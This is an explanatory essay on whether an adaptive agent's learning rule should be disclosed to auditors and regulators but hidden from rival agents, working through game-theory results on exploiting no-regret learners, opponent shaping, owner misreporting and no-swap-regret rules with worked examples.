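# Disclosing an AI agent's learning rule to overseers while hiding it from rival agents

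## What a learning rule is and what a rival gains by knowing it

An adaptive agent is a program that changes how it acts as it gains experience. For example, a pricing agent might raise a price, see sales fall and lower the price again. An agent's *learning rule*, which many papers call an "update rule", is the procedure that determines its next behaviour from its past experience. It includes settings such as how much the agent changes after each result and how far back its memory goes. Sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already leave repeated decisions to algorithms, according to Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect AI systems that adapt to one another to become common, often acting for owners whose interests differ.

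Two groups have reason to want to know an agent's learning rule. *Overseers* are the people entitled to check the agent, such as its developer, an auditor, an evaluator or a regulator. They can use the rule to work out how the agent would behave after experiences it has not had yet, which a record of its past conduct does not show directly. *Counterparts* are the other agents it deals with, and those agents' owners. A counterpart who can predict how the agent will learn can choose its behaviour to teach the agent something profitable to the counterpart. Under *overseer-only disclosure*, overseers know the rule and counterparts do not.

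Hardly anyone has studied that arrangement directly. Related research in game theory and machine learning examines a player who knows how another player learns, but none of the players is an auditor or a regulator. This research is relevant to disclosure because it measures how much a player gains by knowing an opponent's learning rule.

### Five things to disclose or withhold

"Knowing the rule" can mean several things, and a concrete rule makes it easier to pull them apart. Exponential weights is a standard one. In each round the agent picks action $a$ with probability

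$$p_a = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_b (1+\epsilon)^{U_b/h}}$$

where $U_a$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned over all the rounds so far, $h$ is the largest payoff a round can bring, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. With $\epsilon = 1$ and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles every time it would have paid off.

The formula defines the rule's *family*. Follow-the-leader is a different family because it always takes the action with the highest total instead of choosing by probability. A counterpart who knows only the family knows what kind of history changes the agent's behavior, but not how quickly.

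The speed of learning depends on the *settings*, here $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ makes learning slow and steady, and a large one makes it quick but easily thrown off by noise. Neither extreme protects the agent from a rival that knows the rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) identifies two sources of surplus for such a rival in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner is slow to drop bad actions, which gives the rival a surplus that scales as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The learner also responds late to changes in play, which gives a surplus that scales as $\eta T$ over $T$ rounds. At $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ each surplus is about $\sqrt{T}$, which is close to zero per round in a long game.

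The *objective* is the set of payoffs used in $U_a$. Two pricing agents with the same formula and the same $\epsilon$ can move in opposite directions after the same event if one is rewarded for volume and the other for margin. The *current state* is the current value of the totals (in a neural network, the current weights). With exponential weights, the state is hardly secret, because a counterpart who has watched every round and knows the payoffs can add up the totals.

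The last component is the *random draws* that turn the probabilities into an action. Hartline gives a short proof that every deterministic learning rule does badly in the worst case: an adversary who can compute the agent's next action gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 in each round. The agent earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned an average of at least half a point a round. A randomised rule avoids this only while the adversary cannot predict the draws, because a rule with known draws is deterministic. So even a developer who publishes everything else has a reason to keep future draws secret. To replay an old decision exactly, an overseer needs the past draws but not the future ones.

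### Opponent shaping

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own actions to steer how another agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) brought the idea into machine learning with LOLA, the method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Before then, most learning agents treated the other player as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that improves its play on that assumption is called a *naive learner*. M-FOS, a 2022 follow-up to LOLA, did not use an explicit model of the opponent (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that behaves like a shaper using only its own experience, but they note that LOLA and its direct descendants need the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

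The mathematics of LOLA shows where each piece of knowledge goes in. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected long-run payoffs. The naive learner, player 2, takes a step uphill on its own payoff:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

A LOLA player maximises $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, its payoff after the other player has learned, rather than $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. It also accounts for how its own $\theta_1$ affects the direction of the other player's step. To compute this it needs the family (a gradient step), a setting ($\eta$), the objective ($V_2$) and the state ($\theta_2$). The random draws are the only part it does not need, because all the quantities are expectations.

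It can get by with rough versions of some of these. The $\eta$ in the formula is an *assumed* learning rate, which may differ from the opponent's real one, as *COLA* (2022) points out. Foerster and colleagues also tried hiding the state in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. When the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed moves, the figure fell to about 60%, so hiding the state weakened the shaping but did not stop it.

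That experiment had shaping producing cooperation, and this complicates the picture of shaping as theft. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, two players who always cooperate get −1 a round each and two who always defect get −2. Two naive learners ended at −1.99 each. A LOLA agent against a naive learner got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The shaper took the larger share, but the agent whose rule it knew was also better off than before. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use a later shaping method for the common good, to raise total wealth in a simulated economy of companies and investors under climate risk. For disclosure the worry is the narrower case of an *exploiter*, a counterpart that shapes a learner for its own gain. (Theory papers usually write "optimizer".)

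### An exploiter at work

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The learner uses follow-the-leader, which means that in each round it plays the action that would have earned it the most over the previous rounds, taking the leftmost action in a tie. The exploiter chooses a row of the table below, and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the exploiter's payoff first, then the learner's.

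| | Learner: a | Learner: b | Learner: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploiter: a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, *s* |
| **Exploiter: b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, *s* |

The learner gains when it matches the exploiter's action and loses when it doesn't. Column c is a safe option that gives the learner a reward *s* so small that it totals less than one point over the whole game.

If the exploiter had to announce one fixed mixed strategy and stick to it, the best it could do is play a and b half the time each. The learner would then prefer c, and the exploiter would get 0. If the exploiter played one of a or b more often than the other, the learner would match that action and the exploiter would lose on average. Without that restriction, the exploiter could alternate b, a, b, a.

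| Round | Learner's totals for a, b, c | Learner plays | Exploiter plays | Exploiter earns | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, *s* | b | a | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2*s* | c | b | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3*s* | b | a | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4*s* | c | b | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | −1, 1, 5*s* | b | a | 1 | 4 |

From round 3 on, the pattern repeats. Whenever the exploiter has played a and b equally often, their totals cancel and the learner plays c for its small payoff. The exploiter then plays b, which gives column b the highest total. The learner switches to b, and the exploiter plays a and collects a point. The exploiter earns half a point per round this way for as long as the game lasts, while the best fixed strategy earns 0.

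In the same game, an exploiter's gain can depend heavily on one setting, the length of the learner's memory. Ahmadi and colleagues also study learners with limited memory, and the arithmetic is easy to redo for them. If the learner counts only the last round, it always copies the exploiter's previous action, and alternation earns the exploiter a full point every round. If it counts the last two rounds, it always sees one a and one b, so it keeps playing c, and alternation earns nothing from round 3 on. An exploiter who knew the memory was two rounds would play a, a, b, b instead and again earn half a point a round. Hiding the memory length while publishing the family would therefore give some protection, unless rivals can infer the length from the learner's play.

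This game is a bad case for the learner. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct one in which steering gains nothing, because the learner has an action that is best whatever the exploiter does. To see what is typical, they generated 500 games for each setting, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1, and computed how much more the exploiter could earn against follow-the-leader with the best sequence of actions than with the best fixed strategy. The gain was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions, but it was consistently low in general-sum games, where the players' interests partly coincide. Random payoffs don't represent real markets or negotiations well, but these results suggest that the value of knowing a rule depends heavily on how opposed the parties are.

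### Regret, swap regret and the Stackelberg value

The learner in that game could have done far better by playing c throughout. Game theorists measure such shortfalls as regret. Write $x_t$ for the exploiter's action in round $t$, $y_t$ for the learner's, and $u_E$ and $u_L$ for their payoffs. The learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Reg} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_L(x_t, b) - u_L(x_t, y_t)\big]$$

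that is, what the best single action would have earned against the same moves, minus what the learner did earn. A *no-regret rule* is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round goes to zero whatever the other player does. Follow-the-leader fails the test. In the alternating game its regret is about $T/2$.

Exponential weights passes this test. Hartline shows that if the learning rate is tuned to the length of the game, regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ for $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$. With three actions, ten thousand rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, that bound is about 0.02.

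*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It allows a separate correction for each action the learner used:

$$\text{SwapReg} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_L(x_t, \pi(y_t)) - u_L(x_t, y_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is any table of replacements, such as "wherever you played b, play c instead, and leave the rest alone". A *no-swap-regret rule* keeps this quantity growing more slowly than $T$ as well. Blum and Mansour gave a general method, covered in Hartline's review, for converting any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

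The remaining definition gives the exploiter a benchmark. The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can earn by committing to one fixed mixed strategy $\alpha$ to which the other player best responds:

$$V = \max_{\alpha,\, b}\; u_E(\alpha, b) \quad \text{where } b \text{ maximises } u_L(\alpha, \cdot)$$

In the alternating game, $V$, which is what an exploiter could earn by open commitment, is 0. Anything it earns above $V$ comes from steering the learner.

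### What an exploiter can and cannot get

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can earn against an opponent known to use a no-regret rule. The answer depends on which kind the opponent uses.

An exploiter who knows the learner's payoffs can secure about $V$ per round against *any* no-regret rule. The exploiter plays the Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's best by a clear margin. Every round in which the learner plays something else then adds to its regret, so for a no-regret learner the share of such rounds must shrink toward zero. (The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning matched or beaten by some mix of its other actions whatever the exploiter does.) The exploiter needs to know only the learner's objective, so hiding the rule's family,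 settings and draws does not prevent this.

Hiding the objective might at least slow the exploiter down, since it then has to find its Stackelberg strategy by trial. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that the number of rounds this takes against a no-swap-regret learner grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but that it grows exponentially against certain other no-regret learners in certain games.

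The exploiter can do better than $V$ against many common rules. Deng and colleagues call a rule *mean-based* if it gives almost no probability to an action whose total has fallen well behind another's. Exponential weights and several other textbook rules are mean-based. In their example, as before, the exploiter chooses the row and *s* is a small number.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
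|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploiter: Top** | 0, *s* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Exploiter: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value, which is the most the exploiter can get by openly committing to a strategy, is 0. The exploiter wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner responds with Mid and the exploiter gets $-2$. So it plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Mid's total payoff falls to $-T/2$. After the switch, Left's total soon drops below Right's, which has stayed at 0. Mid is now the best response in every round, but its total doesn't get back to 0 until the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the exploiter gets 2 a round, for an average of about 1 a round over the whole game.

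The learner's ordinary regret is low, since no single action would have earned it much more, but its swap regret is about $T/2$, the amount it would have gained by playing Mid whenever it played Right. The exploiter needed to know only that the rule was mean-based, because the same plan works against every rule in that family. In this game, keeping the rule's settings secret would not have protected the learner if the developer had published the family.

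Against a no-swap-regret rule, the exploiter cannot get more than $V$ per round in the long run, even if it knows the rule completely. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, that action must be nearly a best response to the exploiter's average play within each group, or the learner would have swap regret. Each group therefore resembles a Stackelberg commitment paired with its best response, and no such pair gives the exploiter more than $V$. Deng and colleagues prove the same ceiling for every no-regret rule when the learner has only two actions, or when the payoffs always add up to the same constant. The alternating game is nearly constant-sum, so exponential weights would have reduced the exploiter's half point per round to almost nothing there.

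Low swap regret is also necessary for protection across all games. For any learning rule with swap regret $R$, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) constructs games in which an exploiter earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value.

The difficulty of planning gives a learner little protection from an exploiter who knows its rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP (which few computer scientists believe), no efficient method can guarantee a total close to that of the best sequence of actions in every general-sum game against a broad class of mean-based learners, even when the exploiter knows both players' payoffs and the exact rule. But the theorem concerns near-optimal plans in worst-case games with many actions, and an exploiter can profit from a plan as simple as "Top, then Bottom". For small games, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method for learners,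 such as follow-the-leader, that respond only to how often the exploiter has played each action. Its running time over $T$ rounds grows as $k_E^2\,k_L\,T^{k_E}$, where $k_E$ and $k_L$ are the numbers of actions of exploiter and learner. If the exploiter has two actions and the learner three, a thousand rounds take on the order of twelve million steps, which a laptop finishes in moments.

These theorems all concern two players who repeat one fixed game with a short list of actions, and the guarantees hold only as the number of rounds grows large. A language-model agent that negotiates contracts works in a very different setting, and its learning rule may not fit any formula above. If the results carry over, the harm from disclosure depends on the rule. It is large for some rules in some games, and close to zero in the long run for no-swap-regret rules.

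Proposals differ on who should know an agent's learning rule. Under overseer-only disclosure, the developer tells auditors and regulators but not rivals, because the knowledge that lets an auditor predict the agent also lets a rival steer it. Another option is to choose a rule that is safe for everyone to know and publish it. A third is to tell no one and have overseers audit the agent's behavior.

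## The case for telling overseers and not rivals

Telling overseers but not rivals makes sense only if two claims are true. Keeping the rule secret from rivals must protect the agent, or the developer might as well publish it. Overseers must also need the rule itself, because if a record of the agent's conduct is enough for them, the developer has no reason to tell anyone.

### An exploiter that knows neither the rule nor the payoffs

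An exploiter can get about the Stackelberg value $V$ against any no-regret rule, as Deng and colleagues showed, but only if it knows the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study an exploiter that knows its own payoffs and knows that the learner uses some no-regret rule, but doesn't know which rule or the learner's payoffs. They prove that no single strategy gets such an exploiter to $V$ against every no-regret learner in every game.

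The proof needs only two small games. The exploiter's payoffs are the same in both, so it cannot tell from its own earnings table which one it is in. (The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

| Exploiter plays | Learner plays | Exploiter earns | Learner earns in the "always Right" game | Learner earns in the matching game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
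| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the "always Right" game, Right gives the learner a higher payoff whatever the exploiter does, so the exploiter does best by playing Bottom, which earns it 0.1 a round. In the matching game, the exploiter can average nearly 0.5 a round by playing Top slightly more than half the time. The learner's best reply is then Left, and the exploiter gets a full point whenever it plays Bottom.

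Now suppose the learner plays Right every round. An exploiter that does well in the "always Right" game has to answer with Bottom almost every time. In the matching game it sees the same moves, so it answers with Bottom there too and gets 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner earns 1 a round, about half a point more than it would against an exploiter that knew its learning rule.

(Playing Right for ever is not a no-regret rule, since the exploiter might switch to Top. The learner in the proof therefore keeps a running count of what the exploiter has given up by not playing Bottom, and changes to a standard no-regret rule once the count passes a threshold.)

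This theorem is the best formal support for secrecy, but the support is weaker than it seems. The theorem assumes that the payoffs are hidden as well as the rule, and hiding the payoffs matters more. Zhang and colleagues point out that an exploiter who knew which of the two games it was in could steer the learner to $V$, so the exploiter fails because it cannot learn the payoffs. If rivals can guess the objective, the theorem doesn't show that keeping the rule secret protects the learner. Rivals may often be able to guess it, since a retailer's pricing agent, for example, presumably pursues profit, and competitors often have a fair idea of one another's costs.

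The order of the choices also matters, because Zhang and colleagues fix the exploiter's strategy first and then build a learner to defeat it, with a threshold that depends on how much that exploiter is prepared to lose. If the exploiter's loss over a million rounds is around 1,000 points, the threshold is about 31,600 points. Since the exploiter loses 0.1 points in each round of Top, the learner would wait through some 316,000 rounds of Top before it reacted, and in the matching game it would forgo a point in each one. No developer would ship that agent, and an exploiter willing to experiment for longer would trigger the switch anyway. The theorem therefore establishes that no exploiter can beat every rule, but it doesn't provide what a developer would want, which is a rule that no exploiter can beat as long as it stays secret.

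### What the exploiter gains from the rule

If the exploiter knows that the learner uses exponential weights, it can tell the two games apart in one move. It plays Top and watches the learner's probabilities. If Left becomes more likely, the two are playing the matching game.

Zhang and colleagues extend the trick to any *ascent rule*, which always shifts the learner towards whatever would have done better against the exploiter's last move. When each side has two actions, the exploiter can use binary search to find the mix of its own actions that leaves the learner indifferent, without knowing the learner's step size. Testing a mix takes two rounds. The exploiter tests the two extremes and then halves the range ten times, so it can locate the mix to within a thousandth in 24 rounds. Whether a similar search works when the learner has more than two actions is an open problem.

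For larger games they assume more knowledge. The learner uses *mirror ascent*, which chooses its next mix of actions $y_{t+1}$ by

$$y_{t+1} = \arg\max_{y}\;\big\{\eta_t\,(x_t^\top B + \xi_t^\top)\,y - D(y\,\|\,y_t)\big\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the exploiter's mix, $B$ is the learner's payoff table, and $\xi_t$ is noise, which the learner may add to conceal its payoffs. The term $D$ penalises moving far from the current mix, and a function called the *regulariser* defines the distance. The exploiter knows the regulariser and the step sizes $\eta_t$ but not $B$.

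With the most common regulariser, entropy, this rule is exponential weights, and an exploiter can read the payoffs off the learner's moves with a logarithm. If it plays its action $i$, then for any two learner actions $a$ and $b$

$$\ln\frac{y_{t+1,a}}{y_{t+1,b}} - \ln\frac{y_{t,a}}{y_{t,b}} = \eta_t\,\big(B_{ia} - B_{ib} + \xi_{t,a} - \xi_{t,b}\big)$$

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the odds of $a$ over $b$ go from 1 to 1.05. The logarithm of 1.05 is about 0.049. Dividing by the step size gives 0.49, so the learner's payoff against that action is about 0.49 higher from $a$ than from $b$, up to noise. The exploiter repeats the action until the noise averages out, then does the same with each of its other actions. It learns only payoff differences, but these are all it needs to compute its Stackelberg strategy.

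The resulting shortfall from $V$, added up over $T$ rounds, is of order

$$\sqrt{T f(T)} + g(T) + \left(\frac{T}{g(T)}\right)^2$$

where $f(T)$ is the learner's regret and $g(T)$ is a quantity the exploiter picks to decide how long it explores. A typical no-regret rule has $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$. With $g(T) = T^{2/3}$, the first term is $T^{3/4}$ and the other two are $T^{2/3}$ each. Over a million rounds that makes about 31,600 for the leading term, or 3% of the rounds, and 10,000 for each of the others.

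The leading term would remain even if the exploiter knew the payoffs from the start, because it comes from the margin $d$ by which the exploiter must adjust its Stackelberg strategy. This margin reduces the exploiter's total payoff by about $dT$, and the learner can still reply wrongly in roughly $f(T)/d$ rounds. The combined loss is smallest at $d = \sqrt{f(T)/T}$, which is about 0.03 here.

Those figures leave out constants, which can be large. The exploiter needs $2R^2\ln(2mn/\delta)\,(T/g(T))^2$ rounds for each of its actions, where $R$ measures the size of the noise, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With three actions each, a 5% chance of failure and noise as large as the payoffs ($R=1$), that is about 118,000 rounds per action, so the exploiter would spend more than a third of the million rounds exploring. With a tenth of the noise,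 it would need about 3,500 rounds in all. Heavy noise therefore delays the exploiter considerably, but it also makes the learner act on distorted payoffs.

Zhang and colleagues let the exploiter see the learner's probabilities, which makes its task easier than it would be in a real market. There, an exploiter would see only one price or bid per round and would have to estimate the probabilities as they changed.

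The analysis of this attack also assumes that the exploiter knows the step sizes, but it doesn't need to know a constant step size. A wrong guess multiplies every estimated difference by the same factor, so the best reply to each mix stays the same. A developer would therefore gain nothing against this attack by keeping a constant learning rate secret while publishing the family of learning rules, which is the part worth hiding.

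All of this concerns an exploiter that gets exactly $V$, which is also the most an exploiter can get against a no-swap-regret rule. Supporters of secrecy can point out that, in the matching game, such an exploiter already halves the learner's payoff. Even when a rule is as safe as theory allows, its owner can still lose if rivals learn the agent's payoffs.

### Zero-sum games, where only the rule is secret

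In a zero-sum game, a rival who knows its own payoffs also knows the learner's. The learning rule is then the only secret left, so these games are a good setting for studying what hiding it is worth. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies them for learners that use follow-the-regularised-leader, a broad class of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. The rival's total payoff over $T$ rounds always lies between $T$ times the value of the game and that amount plus the learner's regret. Any max-min strategy (one that is best in the worst case) secures the lower figure. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis argue that the rival must exploit the learner's specific update rule to reach the upper one.

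Their own constructions need less than that. A fixed max-min strategy earns a surplus while the learner is slow to drop bad actions, and the exploiter can play it without knowing how the learner learns. They also give a strategy that profits from the learner's late reactions by alternating between two mixes of actions. The exploiter can compute both mixes from the payoff table, without knowing the learner's step size or regulariser, although the guarantee requires a learner in this class with a small enough step size.

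In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter following the recipe first plays rock with probability 5/9 and paper and scissors with probability 2/9 each. The learner shifts towards paper and away from scissors. The exploiter then plays rock with probability 1/9 and the other two with 4/9 each, so its extra scissors beat the learner's extra paper. After two rounds the learner's totals are level again, and the cycle can restart.

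Secrecy protects very little for a well-tuned learner in rock-paper-scissors. Against exponential weights with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the cycle earns about $\eta/27$ a round. At $\eta = 0.001$, a typical order of magnitude for a learning rate tuned to a million rounds, the exploiter collects about 37 points in the whole game. With a learning rate a hundred times higher, it would collect about 3,700. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also ran the alternating strategy against learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, as most deployed agents would. In rock-paper-scissors, the median surplus over 500 runs of 5,000 rounds stayed close to zero.

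Outside these cases they offer two conjectures, neither of which they have proved. They expect that an exploiter who knows the learner's "profile" (its family, step sizes and feedback) but not the payoffs could still recover nearly all of the surplus in most games. That would be good evidence for hiding the rule. But they also expect that an exploiter who knows the payoffs, and that the rule comes from a small set, could identify it with only a logarithmic amount of exploration. A developer who picked a textbook rule would then benefit from hiding it, but not for long.

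The difficulty of planning does not make disclosure safe either. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove a hardness result for exponential weights, but they derive it from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the hard part is the last thousandth or so of the best tour's value. A rival can fall that far short of the perfect plan and still do the learner serious damage. Assos and colleagues also note that an efficient method already exists when each player has only two actions.

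### What a record of conduct leaves out

The learner that plays Right shows why an overseer cannot predict an adaptive agent from its record alone. Against a counterpart that keeps playing Bottom, the learner plays only Right, and so does an agent hard-coded to play Right. If the counterpart changed its play for long enough, only the learner would adapt. An overseer with the code could read a few lines and find how long the change must last before that happens.

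Ordinary settings, such as memory length, cause the same problem. A follow-the-leader agent that remembers only the last 1,000 rounds behaves exactly like one that remembers everything for the first 1,000 rounds, so a test of that length cannot tell them apart. But after a change in the market, the agent with the shorter memory will drop its old behavior much sooner.

An overseer could instead test a copy of the agent on invented histories, resetting it each time, without seeing the code. This is a much better check than reading a log, but there are too many histories to try. If the counterpart has two actions, twenty rounds allow about a million sequences and forty rounds about a trillion. Knowing the learning rule helps the overseer choose which histories to test, because it shows which features of a history the agent responds to.

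An overseer could watch an agent forever and still not learn some facts about its objective. Zhang and colleagues call two payoff tables *equivalent* when one is a positive multiple of the other, plus an amount that depends only on what the counterpart does. They prove that a history with low regret under one table also has low regret under the other, so in general an observer who does not know the agent's learning rule cannot tell the tables apart.

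Part of an agent's objective can matter to a regulator even when it has no effect on the agent's current behaviour. Suppose the owner of a pricing agent adds a bonus to its objective for every round in which a competitor charges a high price. If the agent learns by exponential weights, the bonus doesn't change its conduct, because it raises the totals of all the agent's own actions equally. But if the owner later switches to an opponent-shaping rule, which takes account of how the agent's prices change the competitor's, the same bonus rewards the agent for getting the competitor to raise its price. An overseer could have seen this risk before the switch by reading the objective, but not from the price history alone.

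These arguments concern what an agent's conduct can reveal in principle. We can't infer from them how often deployed agents contain hidden thresholds or odd bonuses, or how much better auditors would do in practice if they had the rule. Overseers also can't always predict a rule's effects by reading it. For a large neural network, the rule may be a page of training code, and the overseer would have to run that code on a copy of the current weights, with realistic data, to see how the agent changes.

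### Owners who give their own agents a false objective

An overseer who knows the family, the settings and the state can still predict the agent wrongly if the owner has given the agent false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that owners often have a reason to do this. In their model, each owner enters private figures, such as costs, into a no-regret agent, and the agents then play one another repeatedly. Although an agent optimises for whatever figures it is given, its owner can profit from entering false ones, because the other agents learn from the agent's behaviour and react to it.

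In the main example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. No-regret agents in this game settle, on average, at the equilibrium for the costs their owners entered.

| Costs entered | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 (one misreports) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
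| 2/5 and 2/5 (both misreport) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that enters 3/8 makes its own agent overproduce. That alone would lower its profit, but the competitor's agent learns to cut back, and the firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. If both firms reason this way, each ends up entering 2/5, and both earn less than if they had been honest.

An overseer that knows the learning rule and takes the true cost of 1/2 from the firm's accounts would predict a quantity of 1/6, but the misreporting firm's agent would produce 1/4, which is 50% more. The overseer therefore also needs the objective the owner actually entered. It still needs the accounts, because the entered cost of 3/8 is an ordinary one and nothing inside the agent shows that it is false.

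Misreporting is sometimes unprofitable and sometimes harmless. In the production game, honesty is stable if one of the firms would produce nothing anyway or if both have zero costs. When the firms do misreport, buyers gain from the lower price, although in some cases the firm with lower costs can misreport by enough to drive the other out of the market and raise its own profit. In a variant of matching pennies, an owner who understates one of its payoffs raises its average from 1/5 to 1/3 if the other stays honest. When both owners use their best misreports, each earns what it would have earned under honest reporting. In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners gain by misreporting in second-price auctions but prefer honesty in first-price ones. An overseer with limited time could use such results to decide whose stated objectives to check against financial records.

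The example also shows a limit to the protection secrecy offers. To choose its false cost, the misreporting firm needs to know what cost the competitor's agent is using and that the agent minimises regret, but not which no-regret rule it uses. The competitor could therefore keep its rule entirely secret and still lose nearly half its profit. Keeping its cost secret would help it more. But an overseer needs to know the agent's objective, which includes that cost, so a file complete enough for the overseer contains the information a rival would most like to steal.

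## The case for publishing the rule and making it safe to know

The case for publishing the rule starts from doubt that a developer can keep a valuable rule secret for as long as the agent runs. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should use a cipher that stays secure even after the enemy has captured the whole system, so that only the key needs protection. An army can replace a leaked key overnight, but a new cipher takes years. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) makes a similar point about algorithms that screen applicants. It calls secrecy impractical because applicants will eventually learn something about the algorithm.

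Applied to adaptive agents, Kerckhoffs's principle tells a developer to choose a learning rule that rivals gain nothing by knowing, and then to publish it. Overseers read the same document as everyone else, so nobody has to tell them apart from rivals. The leading candidates are the no-swap-regret rules, which hold even a fully informed exploiter to the Stackelberg value $V$ in the long run. (Training is another route, and DUOS, which was trained against exploiters, is an example.)

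### A no-swap-regret rule, step by step

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) writes out Blum and Mansour's method for a learner with two actions, 0 and 1, that earns a point whenever it matches the counterpart's action. The learner keeps a table of weights $W(a,b)$, one for every pair of actions, all starting at 1. Row $a$ uses exponential weights to track how well each action $b$ would have done when the learner was inclined to play $a$.

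Each round then has three steps.

1. Turn each row into probabilities, $Q(a,b) = W(a,b)\,/\sum_r W(a,r)$.
2. Find the mix $x$ that satisfies $x = xQ$, and draw an action from it.
3. When the counterpart has played $c$, multiply $W(a,c)$ by $e^{\eta\,x(a)}$ in every row.

The condition in step 2 means that if we pick a row with probabilities $x$, and then an action from that row, the action also has probabilities $x$. So we can attribute a share $x(a)$ of the round to row $a$, and step 3 scales each row's learning by its share.

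This example shows what happens when the counterpart plays 1, 1, 0. I set $\eta = \ln 4$, which is far too high for real use, to make the effect visible.

| Round | Row 0's probability of action 1 | Row 1's probability of action 1 | Learner's probability of action 1 | Counterpart plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0 |
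| 4 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 | |

In round 3 the learner leans heavily towards 1 and the counterpart plays 0. Row 1 was responsible for 82% of that round, so it drops from 0.83 to 0.62, while row 0 hardly moves. Plain exponential weights has no separate rows. In Deng and colleagues' "Top, then Bottom" game, the learner therefore had no record of how much worse Right did than Mid in the rounds when it played Right, so the exploiter could keep it playing Right while Mid was the better reply.

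The guarantee comes from adding the rows' regrets. Over $T$ rounds, row $a$ has regret of at most $\ln 2/\eta + (\eta/8)\sum_t x_t(a)^2$. A table of replacements assigns each row one fixed action for all rounds, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of these regrets, which is no more than $2\ln 2/\eta + \eta T/8$. For ten thousand rounds, a learning rate of about 0.033 minimizes this bound, at 83 points, or 0.008 a round.

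With only two actions, the second row adds no real protection. Deng and colleagues show that every no-regret rule is then also a no-swap-regret rule, essentially because replacing every 0 with 1 amounts to always playing 1, which ordinary regret already covers. The extra rows start to matter with three actions.

### What the guarantee costs

The extra rows slow the learner down. With $K$ actions, the same calculation gives a bound of $\sqrt{TK\ln K/2}$. For a hundred actions and ten thousand rounds, that is 0.15 a round, compared with about 0.015 for the ordinary regret of plain exponential weights. The learner needs $K$ times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Hartline adds that an exploiter's payoff can fall to $V$ very slowly even while swap regret shrinks, so a rule that is safe in the limit may be unsafe for the whole life of a product.

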